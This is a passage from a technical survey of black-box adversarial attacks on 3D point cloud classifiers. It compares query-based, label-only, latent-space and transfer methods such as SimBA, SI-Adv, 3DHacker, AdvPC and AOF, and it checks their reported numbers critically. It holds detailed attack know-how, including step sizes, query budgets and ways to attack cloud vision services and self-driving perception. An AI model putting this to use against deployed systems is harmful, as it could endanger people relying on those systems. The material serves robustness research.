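Measuring one coordinate at a time can also waste queries on networks that combine points by taking maxima (max pooling), as PointNet does. If a point supplies none of the maxima, both queries for a coordinate return the same scores, and the attacker learns only that the slope is zero.

Points with zero gradient can make up a large part of the cloud. In a test on PointNet by Tang, Hao and colleagues, I-FGM left 354 of the 1,024 points in place. Estimating the gradient at those points by central differences would take 2,124 queries and return only zeros.

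Larger shifts waste fewer queries because they may push one of a point's features above the current maximum. Random directions avoid most of this waste, since every query also moves the points that supply the maxima. Consistent with this, NES reduced accuracy by 13.4 percentage points on the PointNet with max pooling and by 14.0 on a version that sums the features, so the choice of pooling made little difference.

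### SimBA: steps without a gradient

Guo, Gardner and colleagues found that an attacker doesn't need to estimate the gradient. Their attack on image classifiers, SimBA, starts from a list of orthogonal directions, such as changes to individual pixel values. It picks one at random, moves the image a fixed distance ε along it, and queries the classifier. If confidence in the true class falls, SimBA keeps the move. Otherwise it tries the opposite move, and if neither move lowers the confidence, it drops the direction and picks another.

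SimBA checks only whether the confidence falls, not how far, so it can take a step as soon as a query lowers the confidence. It needed only 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update on average, because the first sign it tried was often the right one. On one ImageNet photograph, either adding or subtracting the change lowered the confidence for 73% of pixel directions and 98% of smooth, low-frequency patterns.

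SimBA needed far fewer queries than gradient estimation. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, it succeeded on 98.6% of images with an average of 1,665 queries. QL-attack, which estimates gradients from random directions, succeeded on 85.4% with 28,174 queries, and its changes were about twice as large by ℓ₂ distance. SimBA needed more queries for targeted attacks, 7,899 on average.

SimBA doesn't rely on a surrogate model or on any property specific to images, so it also works on point clouds. Its search directions are then the cloud's 3,072 coordinates. It tries each at most twice, so the search ends after at most 6,144 queries, plus one for the original cloud.

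### SI-Adv's query attack

Huang and colleagues adapted SimBA to point clouds by using a surrogate model to choose the directions and their order. Each move raises the loss by about ε times the slope along its direction, so starting with the steepest directions takes the fewest moves. The attacker can't see the victim's slopes but can use the surrogate's instead, because different classifiers tend to be sensitive to the same points.

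The attack has four steps:

1. Compute the surrogate's gradient at each point and keep only the part in the tangent plane. The length of this part is the point's sensitivity, and its direction sets the line along which the point may move.
2. Take the most sensitive point not yet tried, move it a distance ε along its line, and query the victim.
3. Keep the move if the victim's confidence in the true class falls. If it doesn't, try the same distance in the opposite direction.
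4. Return the point to its place if neither move helped. Continue with the next point until the label changes or no points remain.

Trying both signs of a surrogate direction corrects it when it points the wrong way. If the direction is perpendicular to the victim's gradient, the attacker wastes both queries.

Each point has one direction instead of three, so the search takes at most 2,048 queries after the first query on the original cloud. That is a third of both SimBA's limit and the number needed for one central-difference gradient. The published pseudocode is slightly wasteful because it omits SimBA's instruction to skip the second sign when the first one works. As printed, the attack would use that second query on the cloud from before the improvement.

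#### The distortion bound

The number of moves also limits the distortion. Moves of different points are at right angles in the space of all 3,072 coordinates, so their squared lengths add up. If the attacker tries T points and keeps some or all of the moves, then

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √T · ε

with equality if every move stays. For example, 25 moves of 0.32 give an ℓ₂ distance of 1.6, and moving all 1,024 points would give 10.24. Each point moves at most once, so no point ends up more than ε from where it started. SimBA obeys the same ℓ₂ bound, but it can move a point along all three axes, which takes the point up to √3 · ε away.

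### Query counts on four victims

Huang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on ModelNet40 with DGCNN as the surrogate and a step size of 0.32. The victim models included PAConv, which adapts its convolution weights to the points' positions, and SimpleView, which classifies depth images of the cloud from several sides. The table also includes SimBA+, which uses the surrogate's ordinary gradient to narrow the search.

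| Victim | SimBA: average queries | SimBA+: average queries | SI-Adv: average queries | SI-Adv: success | SimBA: Chamfer (× 10⁻⁴) | SI-Adv: Chamfer (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAConv | 73.2 | 67.4 | 53.9 | 100.0% | 4.51 | 3.89 |
| CurveNet | 114.5 | 98.9 | 81.5 | 99.9% | 4.67 | 3.97 |
| SimpleView | 119.5 | 115.8 | 101.6 | 100.0% | 8.65 | 7.38 |
| PointNet++ | 683.8 | 603.4 | 417.0 | 95.8% | 3.05 | 2.66 |

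On PAConv, SI-Adv used less than 1% of the queries needed to measure one gradient. SimBA, which has no surrogate, also needed fewer than 120 queries on three of the four victim classifiers, so most of this reduction does not come from SI-Adv's surrogate. The surrogate reduced the count by a further 15–39%.

The largest reduction, on PointNet++, may overstate the benefit of the surrogate. SimBA succeeded on 94.9% of clouds, and its failed attacks can use three times as many queries as SI-Adv's before running out of directions. Huang and colleagues' averages rise steeply in tests where more attacks fail, which suggests that they include failures. If every failed attack used the maximum number of queries, failures would account for about 86 of SI-Adv's average of 417 queries and 313 of SimBA's 684. Successful attacks would then average about 345 and 390 queries, a reduction of 11% instead of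 39%.

Clouds that the victim already misclassifies could instead lower the averages, because the attack on them ends after one query. Huang and colleagues do not say whether they excluded such clouds. Including them would lower the averages for all three attacks, so it should matter less for the comparison between them.

#### PointNet

SI-Adv fooled PointNet with an average of 29.9 queries and a success rate of 99.9%, so max pooling does not protect the network from this attack. The large step size is a likely reason. A point that contributes none of the maximum values may still contribute one after moving by 0.32, whereas a tiny shift would leave the scores unchanged.

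Compared with SI-Adv's white-box version on the same network, the query attack had a slightly higher Chamfer distance (2.39 × 10⁻⁴ against 2.15 × 10⁻⁴) but about twice the Hausdorff distance (4.31 × 10⁻² against 2.04 × 10⁻²). With about 30 queries, the attacker can move at most about 30 points on average, and a few large moves barely raise the Chamfer distance. The white-box version spreads smaller changes over many more points.

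#### How much the surrogate matters

Replacing the DGCNN surrogate with the weaker PointNet made little difference to SI-Adv. It needed 55.3 queries on PAConv, 86.6 on CurveNet and 105.7 on SimpleView, 3% to 6% more than with DGCNN, and its success rates fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. A transfer attack depends much more on the choice of surrogate because it cannot correct a bad direction, whereas SI-Adv checks each move against the victim's score and keeps it only if it helped.

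A PointNet surrogate provides neither a rank nor a direction for points that supply none of its maxima. This could explain the slightly lower success rates, although Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The ranking method had a larger effect. Huang and colleagues also tried ranking points with a saliency map, which scores each point by how much its removal would change the result. With this ranking, the attack on PointNet++ needed 987.9 queries and succeeded on 92.6% of clouds, worse than with SimBA's random order. Removing a point resembles moving it very far, so the points whose removal matters most are not necessarily the best ones to shift.

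### The large step size

A step of 0.32 is very large for an attack that is meant to go unnoticed. SI-Adv's white-box version takes steps of 0.007 and limits each coordinate's total change to 0.16. Huang and colleagues describe their clouds as scaled to a unit cube. If the cube's sides have length 1, a single step of 0.32 covers almost a third of its width. If the clouds were scaled to a sphere of radius 1, which is more common, the step would cover 16% of the diameter.

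Huang and colleagues tried step sizes ε from 0.08 to 0.32. As the step size increased, success stayed near 100%, the number of queries fell rapidly, and the ℓ₂ and Chamfer distances grew. If every move raises the loss in proportion to ε and all directions are equally steep, the number of moves needed, T, is proportional to 1/ε. The ℓ₂ distance, given by the distortion bound √T · ε, is then proportional to √ε. Under these assumptions, going from 0.08 to 0.32 would cut the queries to a quarter and double the ℓ₂ distance.

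No single attack therefore combines the low query counts with the low distortions of white-box attacks. An attacker who makes smaller moves needs more of them, and eventually uses up the list of 1,024 directions. Smaller moves also change the confidence less, and these changes are harder to detect if the classifier rounds its scores. An attacker could start with large steps and then use further queries to shrink the successful change, but the published algorithm stops as soon as the label changes.

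A move that long can take a point well off a curved surface, even if it stays within the tangent plane. On a ball of radius 0.5, a tangential move of 0.32 leaves the point about 0.09 from the surface.

### Other attacks that use queries

Few published attacks on point cloud classifiers are score-based. Liu and colleagues mention only "a few works" that use the victim model's raw scores, and Pang and colleagues describe black-box studies as few. Huang and colleagues call their attack the first query-based one on point clouds, but Wicker and Kwiatkowska had already used scores to choose which points to remove.

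*Eidos* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), one of the few later examples, separates the search for a wrong label from the reduction of distortion. The white-box version follows the gradient until the victim model misclassifies the cloud. It then moves at right angles to the gradient, in a direction that reduces the distortion, so that the label should stay wrong. Zhang and colleagues adapted this to the score-based setting and tested it on PAConv, with DGCNN as the surrogate and a step of 0.32. Both Eidos and SI-Adv succeeded on every cloud. Eidos had a 4% lower Chamfer distance and a 2% lower Hausdorff distance, but took 13% longer.

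Zhang and colleagues do not report query counts, so it is unclear whether Eidos uses queries more efficiently. Their ℓ₂ distance of 3.73 for SI-Adv is also hard to reconcile with the earlier results. At a step of 0.32, that distance requires about 136 moves, far more than the average of 53.9 queries in Huang and colleagues' test allows. If 3.73 is the squared distance, it corresponds to about 36 moves, which is consistent with that average.

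#### Searching for a rotation

An attacker can also rotate the whole object without changing its shape. *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a rotation by three angles and divides the possible angles into 64 regions. The attack keeps a running estimate of how often rotations from each region fool the classifier. It then uses Thompson sampling, which favours the regions that look most promising but sometimes tries others.

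With up to ten attempts per cloud, this attack fooled four classifiers on 95.7% to 98.3% of the ModelNet40 objects they had classified correctly. It carries its estimates over from one object to the next, so earlier queries help with later objects. However, a single attempt already succeeded on 80% to 93% of objects, so the high success rates are due more to the classifiers' weakness to rotation than to the search. The classifiers had been trained with rotations around only one axis. When Zhao and colleagues limited the angles to 2.81 degrees in either direction, the attack fooled PointNet on only 5.5% of objects, even with up to 100 attempts.

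The attack learns only from whether the label changed. It uses confidence scores only at the end, to pick the rotation that gives the true class the lowest confidence. Rotation preserves the distances between an object's points, so the size of a rotation can't be compared with the Chamfer or ℓ₂ distance of an attack that moves individual points.

#### Starting from a transferred cloud

SI-Adv uses a surrogate to choose perturbation directions but starts from the original cloud. An attacker could instead run a full transfer attack first and begin a score-based search only if it fails. Adversarial clouds that CoSA generated on PointNet fooled DGCNN 55.1% of the time, so one query per cloud would be enough to confirm success on more than half of them. The search could then start from the remaining clouds, some of which may already be close to the victim's decision boundary.

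The combination might save fewer queries than this suggests, because clouds on which transfer fails are probably harder to attack than average and would enter the search with some of the distortion budget already used. Published tests of this combination on point cloud classifiers are hard to find. A useful test would compare it with SI-Adv at the same final distortion and count every query, including the one that checks the transferred cloud.

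#### Training a copy of the victim

An attacker can also use queries to build a better surrogate by training another model to reproduce the victim's answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls this substitute model training. The attacker can then run white-box attacks on the copy without further queries, and does not need the victim's original training data.

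*Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) describes the process as a cycle. The attacker queries the victim with a first set of inputs, trains the copy on the victim's outputs, and uses the copy to choose the next inputs. This can take a very large number of queries. In one image study the paper cites, 20 million queries raised a copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, from 76.8% to 88.1%. With the same number of queries, SI-Adv could attack about 48,000 clouds on PointNet++, the victim in the table that required the most queries per cloud.

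An attacker may not need such an accurate copy, since only its gradients have to resemble the victim's. The work of training the copy is also spread over all the clouds the attacker uses it on. Both points are speculative for point clouds, because published attacks that train a copy of a point cloud classifier seem to be rare or absent. Testing such an attack would also help research on transfer, where the surrogate and the victim usually share a training set.

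### Whether a deployed system reveals its scores

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack works only if the attacker can obtain the victim model's output scores. They suggest that makers of self-driving cars could block it by encrypting or otherwise protecting the scores. Liu and Hu (2025), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, go further, stating that real 3D applications share neither parameters nor raw scores with users. *3DHacker* raises a similar objection to score-based attacks. Both papers propose attacks that need only labels, so the objection helps their case, and neither supports it with a survey of products.

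Some image services reveal confidence scores. Guo and colleagues used SimBA to attack Google Cloud Vision, which returned a list of the most likely labels with a confidence for each. The service did not return a score for every possible label, so the attack lowered the highest score among the image's original top three labels. It removed all three from 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries. A point cloud service with similar output would be open to the same method.

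Query attacks are also harder to run against a car or robot, which reads its own sensors and does not accept coordinate files from outsiders. Huang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could 3D-print the altered shape or feed false signals to the laser scanner. Either way, the attacker would have to reproduce each small change physically and read the resulting score, perhaps hundreds of times. It would be more practical to find the adversarial cloud on an accessible copy of the same system and build only the final shape.

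The attack is better suited to robustness testing, which Huang and colleagues give as one of their motives. A company may refuse to show its model to outside testers but still let them submit point clouds and read the confidence scores. The testers then have no access to the model's gradients, but they can make thousands of queries without hiding them.

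## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Labels are informative only near the boundary between two classes, so most hard-label attacks find that boundary and stay on it. Unlike SI-Adv, they start from an input that the classifier already mislabels and use queries to make it look more like the original.

### The decision-boundary method on images

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, developed a version for image classifiers that later attacks build on. A targeted attack starts from an image of the target class. An untargeted one starts from the original, blended with enough random noise to change its label. The attack then repeats three steps:

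1. Search for the boundary on the straight line between the current image and the original. Query the midpoint, keep the half where the label changes, and repeat. Ten queries narrow the position down to a thousandth of the line's length.
2. Add small random changes to the boundary image, query each result, and use the answers to estimate the boundary's normal, the perpendicular direction that leads into the wrong class.
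3. Step along the estimated normal, halving the step if the wrong label disappears. The next search towards the original starts from there and usually meets the boundary closer to the original.

An earlier method, Boundary Attack, also tried random changes but discarded those that no longer produced the wrong label. Chen and colleagues use these failed changes too, since each one shows which side of the boundary it landed on. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries, their altered images had a median ℓ₂ distance of 0.41 from the originals, compared with 5.91 for Boundary Attack.

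A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, as many as a cloud of 1,024 points. On these images, the same attack had a median distance of 2.53 after 1,000 queries and 0.21 after 20,000. The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 0.33, so the label-only attack needed roughly 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match it.

### How much a label reveals

Suppose the attacker has a cloud P on the boundary and adds B random changes v₁, …, v_B to it, one at a time. Let φᵢ be 1 if the victim gives P + vᵢ the label the attacker wants, and −1 if it doesn't. The estimated normal points along the sum

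φ₁v₁ + φ₂v₂ + … + φ_B v_B

To see how good the estimate is, treat the boundary as flat near P, choose axes so that the true normal is the first axis, and scale the changes so that every entry is a standard normal number. The answer φᵢ is then just the sign of the first entry of vᵢ. Multiplying by it makes that entry positive, with an average of √(2/π), or about 0.80. As with scores, the other d − 1 entries average out to nearly zero, with variance 1/B. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is therefore about

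√( (2B/π) / (2B/π + d − 1) )

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) derives a more general formula that also covers classifiers with random outputs. The table gives the cosine for a point cloud with d = 3,072.

| Queries | Cosine with the true normal | Where this number occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.08 | First round of the extended 3DHacker attack |
| 50 | 0.10 | Every round of *3DHacker* |
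| 300 | 0.24 | Last round of the extended attack |
| 4,800 | 0.71 | Far more than either attack uses in a round |

A cosine of 0.08 is poor, but a direction chosen at random would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

The formula is the same as for confidence scores, except that 2B/π replaces B. A label-only attacker therefore needs about 1.6 times as many random directions for the same accuracy. But each direction takes only one query with labels, whereas a central difference on scores takes two, so 600 queries give a cosine of 0.33 from labels and 0.30 from scores. Labels are this informative only at the boundary.

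If the cloud lies two noise standard deviations from the boundary, about 98% of the answers are the same, and 300 queries give a cosine of 0.03 instead of 0.24. The attacker therefore needs more queries to return to the boundary before each estimate. One wrong answer can also send this search to the wrong part of the line. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues randomly changed 5% of a digit classifier's answers, HopSkipJumpAttack's median distortion rose from 0.006 to 0.022. A point cloud classifier that samples its input at random could cause similar trouble.

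### Why averaging coordinates fails

Image attacks can search the line between two images because pixels have fixed positions. Halfway between an image of a cat and an image of a dog, each pixel is the average of the two pixels at that position, and the result looks like a double exposure.

The rows of a point cloud have no such correspondence. If one cloud lists the points (−1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) and another lists the same points in the opposite order, averaging them row by row puts both points at (0, 0, 0), even though the two shapes are identical. With a chair and an airplane, row 17 might pair a point on the chair's leg with a point on the wing, while row 18 pairs a neighbouring point on the leg with one on the tail. Neighbouring points then move in unrelated directions, which breaks up the surface.

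An attacker could prevent the collapse in the example by pairing nearby points before averaging, though the points of a chair and an airplane still have no natural correspondence. Neither *3DHacker* nor its extension tests this pairing.

### Mixing two clouds by frequency

*3DHacker* instead mixes the clouds' graph Fourier coefficients, which are ordered by frequency rather than by how the file lists the points. The paper calls its attack the first label-only attack on point clouds, although the evolutionary attack from 2020 also used only labels.

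The attack links each point to its 10 nearest neighbours, transforms both clouds, and computes

mixed coefficient = α · (source coefficient) + (1 − α) · (target coefficient)

Here the source is the cloud under attack, and the target is a cloud of another class. The source's weight α starts at 0.85 for low frequencies, which preserves most of its overall shape, and at 0.2 for high frequencies, so most of the fine detail comes from the target. If the classifier still predicts the correct label, the attack lowers the weights.

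The attack makes one candidate from each of several target clouds and keeps the least distorted candidate that fools the victim. It then runs a binary search along the straight line from this candidate to the source. This step averages coordinates, which can work because each point of the candidate corresponds to a point of the source. That correspondence requires the inverse transform to use the source's own frequency patterns, which the paper doesn't state.

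Mixing frequencies avoids the ordering problem but does not create a meaningful blend of two shapes. The tenth pattern on a chair and the tenth pattern on an airplane vary differently across their surfaces. Even the sign of a coefficient is arbitrary, because multiplying a pattern by −1 leaves it equally valid. The mixture may therefore be closer to a structured disturbance of the chair than to a blend of chair and airplane. Replacing the target's coefficients with random numbers of the same size would show whether the target shape matters.

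#### Learned weights

Liu and colleagues extended the attack by learning the weights instead of fixing them. They train a small network to distinguish mixed clouds from original ones, then adjust α until the network classifies the mixed clouds as original. An added penalty keeps the changes mostly in the high frequencies. Learning the weights uses only shape data, so it requires no queries to the victim. The attacker stores the learned weights by class and picks from them during the attack. Learning new weights for every pair of clouds reduced the Hausdorff distance slightly, from 0.0123 to 0.0117, but increased the time per cloud from 2.4 to 14.7 seconds.

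It is less clear how much the learned weights help. With fixed weights, the attack on PointNet succeeded 92.7% of the time in one of Liu and colleagues' tests and 100% of the time in another that seems to use the same components.

#### Frequencies against coordinates

Both papers replaced the frequency mixing with coordinate mixing or random noise and left the rest of the attack unchanged. Both attacked PointNet, and the Hausdorff distances are squared.

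| Starting cloud | *3DHacker*: Hausdorff | *3DHacker*: ℓ₂ | Extension: success | Extension: Hausdorff | Extension: ℓ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed frequencies | 0.0136 | 0.86 | 100% | 0.0123 | 0.81 |
| Mixed coordinates | 0.0275 | 1.44 | 82.4% | 0.0354 | 1.84 |
| Source plus random noise | 0.0256 | 0.97 | 86.1% | 0.0371 | 1.64 |

Mixing frequencies gave about half the Hausdorff distance of mixing coordinates in *3DHacker* and about a third in the extension. In both papers, mixing coordinates also gave a larger ℓ₂ distance than random noise, which fits the argument that row-by-row averaging damages the shape.

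The success rates are harder to interpret. In a targeted attack, mixing in enough of the target's coordinates eventually produces the target cloud, which should have the target label, so a rate of 82.4% suggests an unstated limit on distortion. Random noise isn't directed at the chosen class, so its rate of 86.1% is surprisingly high. The extension may have tested random noise with *3DHacker*'s easier rule, which counts any wrong label as a success, instead of its own, which requires the chosen label.

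Liu and colleagues also tested frequency mixing on PAConv by adding it to a basic version of the attack that lacked learned weights and the improved search. The Hausdorff distance fell from 0.0413 to 0.0098, but the success rate also fell, from 79.4% to 72.9%. The evidence that frequency mixing reduces distortion is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raises the success rate.

### Moving along the boundary

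Once *3DHacker* has found a point cloud on the decision boundary, it proceeds much like HopSkipJumpAttack. In each of 200 rounds, it estimates the boundary's normal from 50 queries, steps along it, and searches back towards the source cloud. Raising the number of queries per estimate from 10 to 50 reduced the final ℓ₂ distance on PointNet from 1.37 to 0.86. With 70 queries the distance rose to 0.91, although more queries should improve the estimate. Differences of about 5% between versions of the attack may therefore be due to chance, including the extension's reduction in ℓ₂ distance from 0.86 to 0.81.

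#### The semicircle search

The extension replaces the straight search with one along a semicircle. Let r be the distance from the source to the current boundary cloud, and draw a semicircle with this line as its diameter. A point on the semicircle, seen from the source at an angle ψ to the diameter, is at a distance of

r · cos ψ

Every other point on the semicircle is therefore closer to the source than the current cloud is. At 60 degrees, for example, the distance is half of r. The attacker increases the angle until the classifier no longer predicts the wrong label, then runs a binary search over the angle to locate the boundary.

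The path is circular because the shortest line from the source to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, and all points where lines from the two ends of a diameter meet at a right angle lie on a circle. If the boundary is flat, the search therefore finds the nearest boundary point within its plane.

The result depends on which plane the attacker searches. The image attack SurFree chooses random planes, while CGBA uses the plane that contains the current image and the estimated normal (*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, 2025). Liu and colleagues say that using the normal distinguishes their attack from SurFree, but Reza, Rahmati and colleagues had already introduced this for images in *CGBA* (2023).

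Suppose the boundary is flat and the line from the original cloud to the current adversarial cloud makes an angle of 60 degrees with the true normal. The nearest boundary point is then half as far from the original as the current cloud is, and one semicircle search would find it if the estimate of the normal were perfect. If the cosine between the estimated and true normals is 0.24, one search shortens the distance by about 6%, and if it is 0.08, by less than 1%. The attack therefore needs many rounds, even though each search finds the best point in its plane.

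Reza and colleagues found that boundaries often curve more strongly in targeted attacks, where their CGBA search can end far from the best point. For this case they developed CGBA-H, which looks for a point on the semicircle that keeps the target label, then searches along a straight line from there to the source. Liu and colleagues' attack is targeted but follows the original CGBA search, so CGBA-H might improve it.

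#### Whether searching in frequencies helps

Both versions of the attack also search in the frequency domain. *3DHacker* does this when the coordinate search gets stuck in a "trap", where small steps in almost any direction restore the correct label. When nearly all the queries return the same label, the estimated normal to the decision boundary is little more than an average of random vectors.

Removing the frequency search increased the Hausdorff distance on PointNet from 0.0136 to 0.0198 in *3DHacker* and from 0.0123 to 0.0253 in the extension. Using only the frequency search was even worse, at 0.0598 and 0.0384, respectively.

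Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to a cloud being at different distances from the source in coordinates and in frequencies. But the ℓ₂ distances must be equal if both clouds use the same graph, because the transform then only rotates or reflects the axes. A semicircle therefore remains a semicircle of the same size, and normally distributed noise remains normally distributed. The frequency search can differ from a coordinate search only if the attack rebuilds the graph for each cloud or changes the size of the noise or the step.

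Step size is a plausible explanation for the results of *3DHacker*, whose frequency steps have a fixed length of 5.0. Its coordinate steps are never longer than the current distance to the source, which is about 0.9 at the end of the attack. *3DHacker* argues that coordinate steps as long as the frequency steps would create outliers, but does not test them.

Using frequencies could help more if the attacker restricted the noise to some of them. The 100 lowest frequencies have 300 coefficients across the three coordinates. In that smaller space, 30 queries would give a cosine of 0.24, the same as 300 queries in the full space. The attacker would gain accuracy if more than about a third of the normal's length lay in those frequencies. Image attacks such as QEBA restrict their noise in a similar way, but neither point cloud attack does.

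### Queries on ModelNet40

Liu and colleagues split the average number of queries for their 250 ModelNet40 objects (25 from each of ten classes) into queries that find the first boundary cloud and queries that improve it.

| Victim | First boundary cloud | Improvement | Total | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 124 | 2,281 | 2,405 | 100% |
| PointNet++ | 156 | 2,644 | 2,800 | 100% |
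| DGCNN | 142 | 2,518 | 2,660 | 100% |

The attacker uses about 95% of the queries to reduce the distortion, which by some measures ends up similar to that of white-box attacks. SI-Adv uses about 30 queries on PointNet, but this count is not comparable because the attack uses the classifier's scores, succeeds with any wrong label and does not refine the result.

Even with no failures in 250 objects, the true failure rate could be about 1%. The test also leaves out 30 of ModelNet40's 40 classes, so it does not show 100% success across the dataset. On ScanObjectNN, *3DHacker* reports Hausdorff distances of 0.0243 on Point Transformer and 0.0294 on Point-BERT, but gives no query counts for these results.

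#### What a smaller budget achieves

On PointNet, Liu and colleagues also varied the number of queries available for each cloud.

| Query budget | Success | Hausdorff (squared) | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.4% | 0.0354 | 0.0058 |
| 1,000 | 94.2% | 0.0216 | 0.0024 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 2,405 | 100% | 0.0123 | 0.0011 |
| 4,000 | 100% | 0.0105 | 0.0009 |

Taking square roots puts the farthest point about 0.19 from the original cloud at 500 queries and 0.11 at 2,405. In a cloud of radius 1, 0.19 is nearly a tenth of the object's full width. Going from 2,405 to 4,000 queries reduces the Hausdorff distance by only another 15%.

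The attack finds its first boundary cloud after 124 queries on average, and it always has a cloud with the target label after that. If 18% of attacks fail at 500 queries, either some clouds take far longer than average to reach the boundary or success also requires low distortion. Liu and colleagues reject starting clouds with a point more than 0.2 from the source, but they do not say whether this limit applies to the final result. The 500-query row also has the same success rate (82.4%) and Hausdorff distance (0.0354) as the test of coordinate mixing, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

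#### A query count that does not add up

The reported query totals conflict with the attack's settings. Liu and colleagues run 100 rounds and use 30√t queries to estimate the normal in round t. These estimates alone take about 20,100 queries, more than eight times the total reported for PointNet. The 2,281 queries for improving the cloud average about 23 per round, fewer than the 30 needed to estimate the normal in the first round.

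The reported number may cover only the semicircle searches, which could plausibly take 23 queries per round. The full attack would then take about 22,500 queries, making it less efficient than the older search, for which Liu and colleagues report 13,392. The older number fits that search's settings, since 200 rounds with 50 queries each account for 10,000 queries and leave about 17 per round for the step and the binary search.

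Alternatively, the attack may have stopped early. 2,281 queries would cover about 23 rounds of normal estimates and almost nothing else. But in a separate test, 30 rounds gave a Hausdorff distance of 0.0273, more than twice the 0.0123 reported for the full attack. Counting the calls to the victim in a new run would resolve the question. Until then, 2,405 is best treated as a lower estimate of the number of queries needed.

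The comparison with image methods is less affected, because it concerns distortion. *3DHacker* includes a point cloud version of a 2021 label-only image attack. On PointNet, that version reached a Hausdorff distance of 0.0814, six times that of the paper's own attack.

*NoPain* (2025) criticises boundary attacks on point clouds for optimising each adversarial cloud separately, which takes time and ties the result to one model. Fooling a classifier on a thousand objects requires a thousand searches, each using a reported 2,405 queries.

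### Searching in a generative model's latent space

The number of queries needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of dimensions, d, so an attacker can save queries by searching a smaller space, such as the latent space of an autoencoder. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder reconstructs the input from it. With a 256-number code, 30 queries would give a cosine of 0.26 within the latent space, compared with 0.08 for a full point cloud.

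Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, apply this idea to images. They encode the original image as z₀ and run CGBA's semicircle search on the latent code. For each new code z, they query the victim with

x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀)

where x₀ is the original image and G is the decoder. Earlier latent attacks queried G(z) itself, so every image also contained the decoder's reconstruction errors. Subtracting G(z₀) removes most of them. At 5,000 queries, the altered images scored above 0.99 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1.

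Khine and colleagues also state that the subtraction expands the search space from k dimensions to as many as 2k, where k is the length of the code. That bound applies to differences between any two decoded images. In an attack on one image, z₀ is fixed and only z varies, so the search has at most k dimensions. If that space contains no small change that fools the victim, more queries will not find one.

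No published attack seems to use a label-only boundary search in the latent space of a point cloud model. The closest work is *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a shape in small steps, and guides it with the latent codes of other classes. The paper reports success rates of about 90%. It mentions queries as a way to strengthen the attack but does not describe a search along the victim's decision boundary.

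Adapting Khine and colleagues' method would bring back the problem of unordered points. Subtracting G(z₀) from G(z) makes sense only if corresponding rows of the two decoded clouds describe the same point. A decoder that moves a fixed set of starting points into place could provide this correspondence. The attacker would also have to match the decoded points to those of the original cloud before adding the difference.

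## Reducing dependence on the surrogate model

A transfer attacker has only the surrogate's gradient, but can choose which clouds to compute it on. An ordinary attack uses the current adversarial cloud. The attacks in this section also use altered copies of it, and most of them minimise some version of

(1 − γ) · L(f(P′)) + γ · L(f(T(P′)))

where f is the surrogate, L is the misclassification loss, P′ is the adversarial cloud, T alters it, and γ sets the weight of the altered copy. If a perturbation works only because of a quirk in the surrogate, a modest alteration will often undo it. The second term therefore favours changes that survive T and, the attacker hopes, a change of classifier as well. CFG, MAT-Adv and CoSA instead aim at structure that classifiers share.

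### AdvPC: fooling the surrogate after reconstruction

In AdvPC, T is an autoencoder, which rebuilds the cloud from a short code. Hamdi and colleagues trained it on ModelNet40 and froze it during the attack.

The autoencoder has learned only ordinary shapes, so it tends to remove stray points and noise. In one example, PointNet correctly labelled clouds from 3D-Adv and KNN again after the autoencoder cleaned them up. To survive this, an attack has to change something the autoencoder encodes, such as the object's proportions. A toilet perturbed by AdvPC came out of the autoencoder looking like a chair.

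With γ = 0.25 and a cap of 0.18, AdvPC clouds made on PointNet fooled DGCNN 22.4% of the time, compared with 6.8% for 3D-Adv. For clouds made on DGCNN and tested on the single-scale version of PointNet++, the rate rose from 31.2% to 64.4%. The extra term lowered success on the surrogate itself, from 100% to 94.8% on DGCNN. Loosening the cap to 0.45 did not improve transfer from PointNet to DGCNN, where AdvPC's success rate was 20.4%.

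AdvPC may also overfit its autoencoder, producing point clouds that still fool the classifier after passing through that autoencoder but often fail after passing through another. When Hamdi and colleagues put a newly trained autoencoder in front of DGCNN as a defence, AdvPC's success rate on DGCNN, its own surrogate, dropped from 94.8% to 17.2%.

### AOF: perturbing the overall shape

In *Boosting 3D Adversarial Attacks with Attacking On Frequency*, T keeps only the 100 lowest of the cloud's 1,024 graph frequencies:

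T(P′) = V Vᵀ P′

The columns of V are the first 100 frequency patterns of the original cloud. AOF also updates only the low-frequency part of the perturbation, so the attack bends the shape instead of roughening the surface.

The paper argues that all classifiers need the overall shape, but each picks up different noise from the fine detail. Its evidence is a test on clouds that kept only their 100 lowest frequencies. Accuracy on the ModelNet40 training set was still 96.5% for PointNet, 89.4% for PointNet++, 88.5% for DGCNN and 93.7% for PointConv, a network that applies convolutions to points. The classifiers had trained on this set, so accuracy on new clouds could be lower.

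Among clouds that the victim originally classified correctly, AOF transferred from PointNet to DGCNN on 29.4% and AdvPC on 14.8%. The rates on PointNet++ were 57.2% and 30.4%. In the paper's tests, average transfer rose and then fell as the number of frequencies increased, reaching its minimum at 1,024, where T no longer changes the cloud. This is good evidence that the restriction itself helps, although the versions shared only a cap and may have used different amounts of it.

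#### Victims with different training

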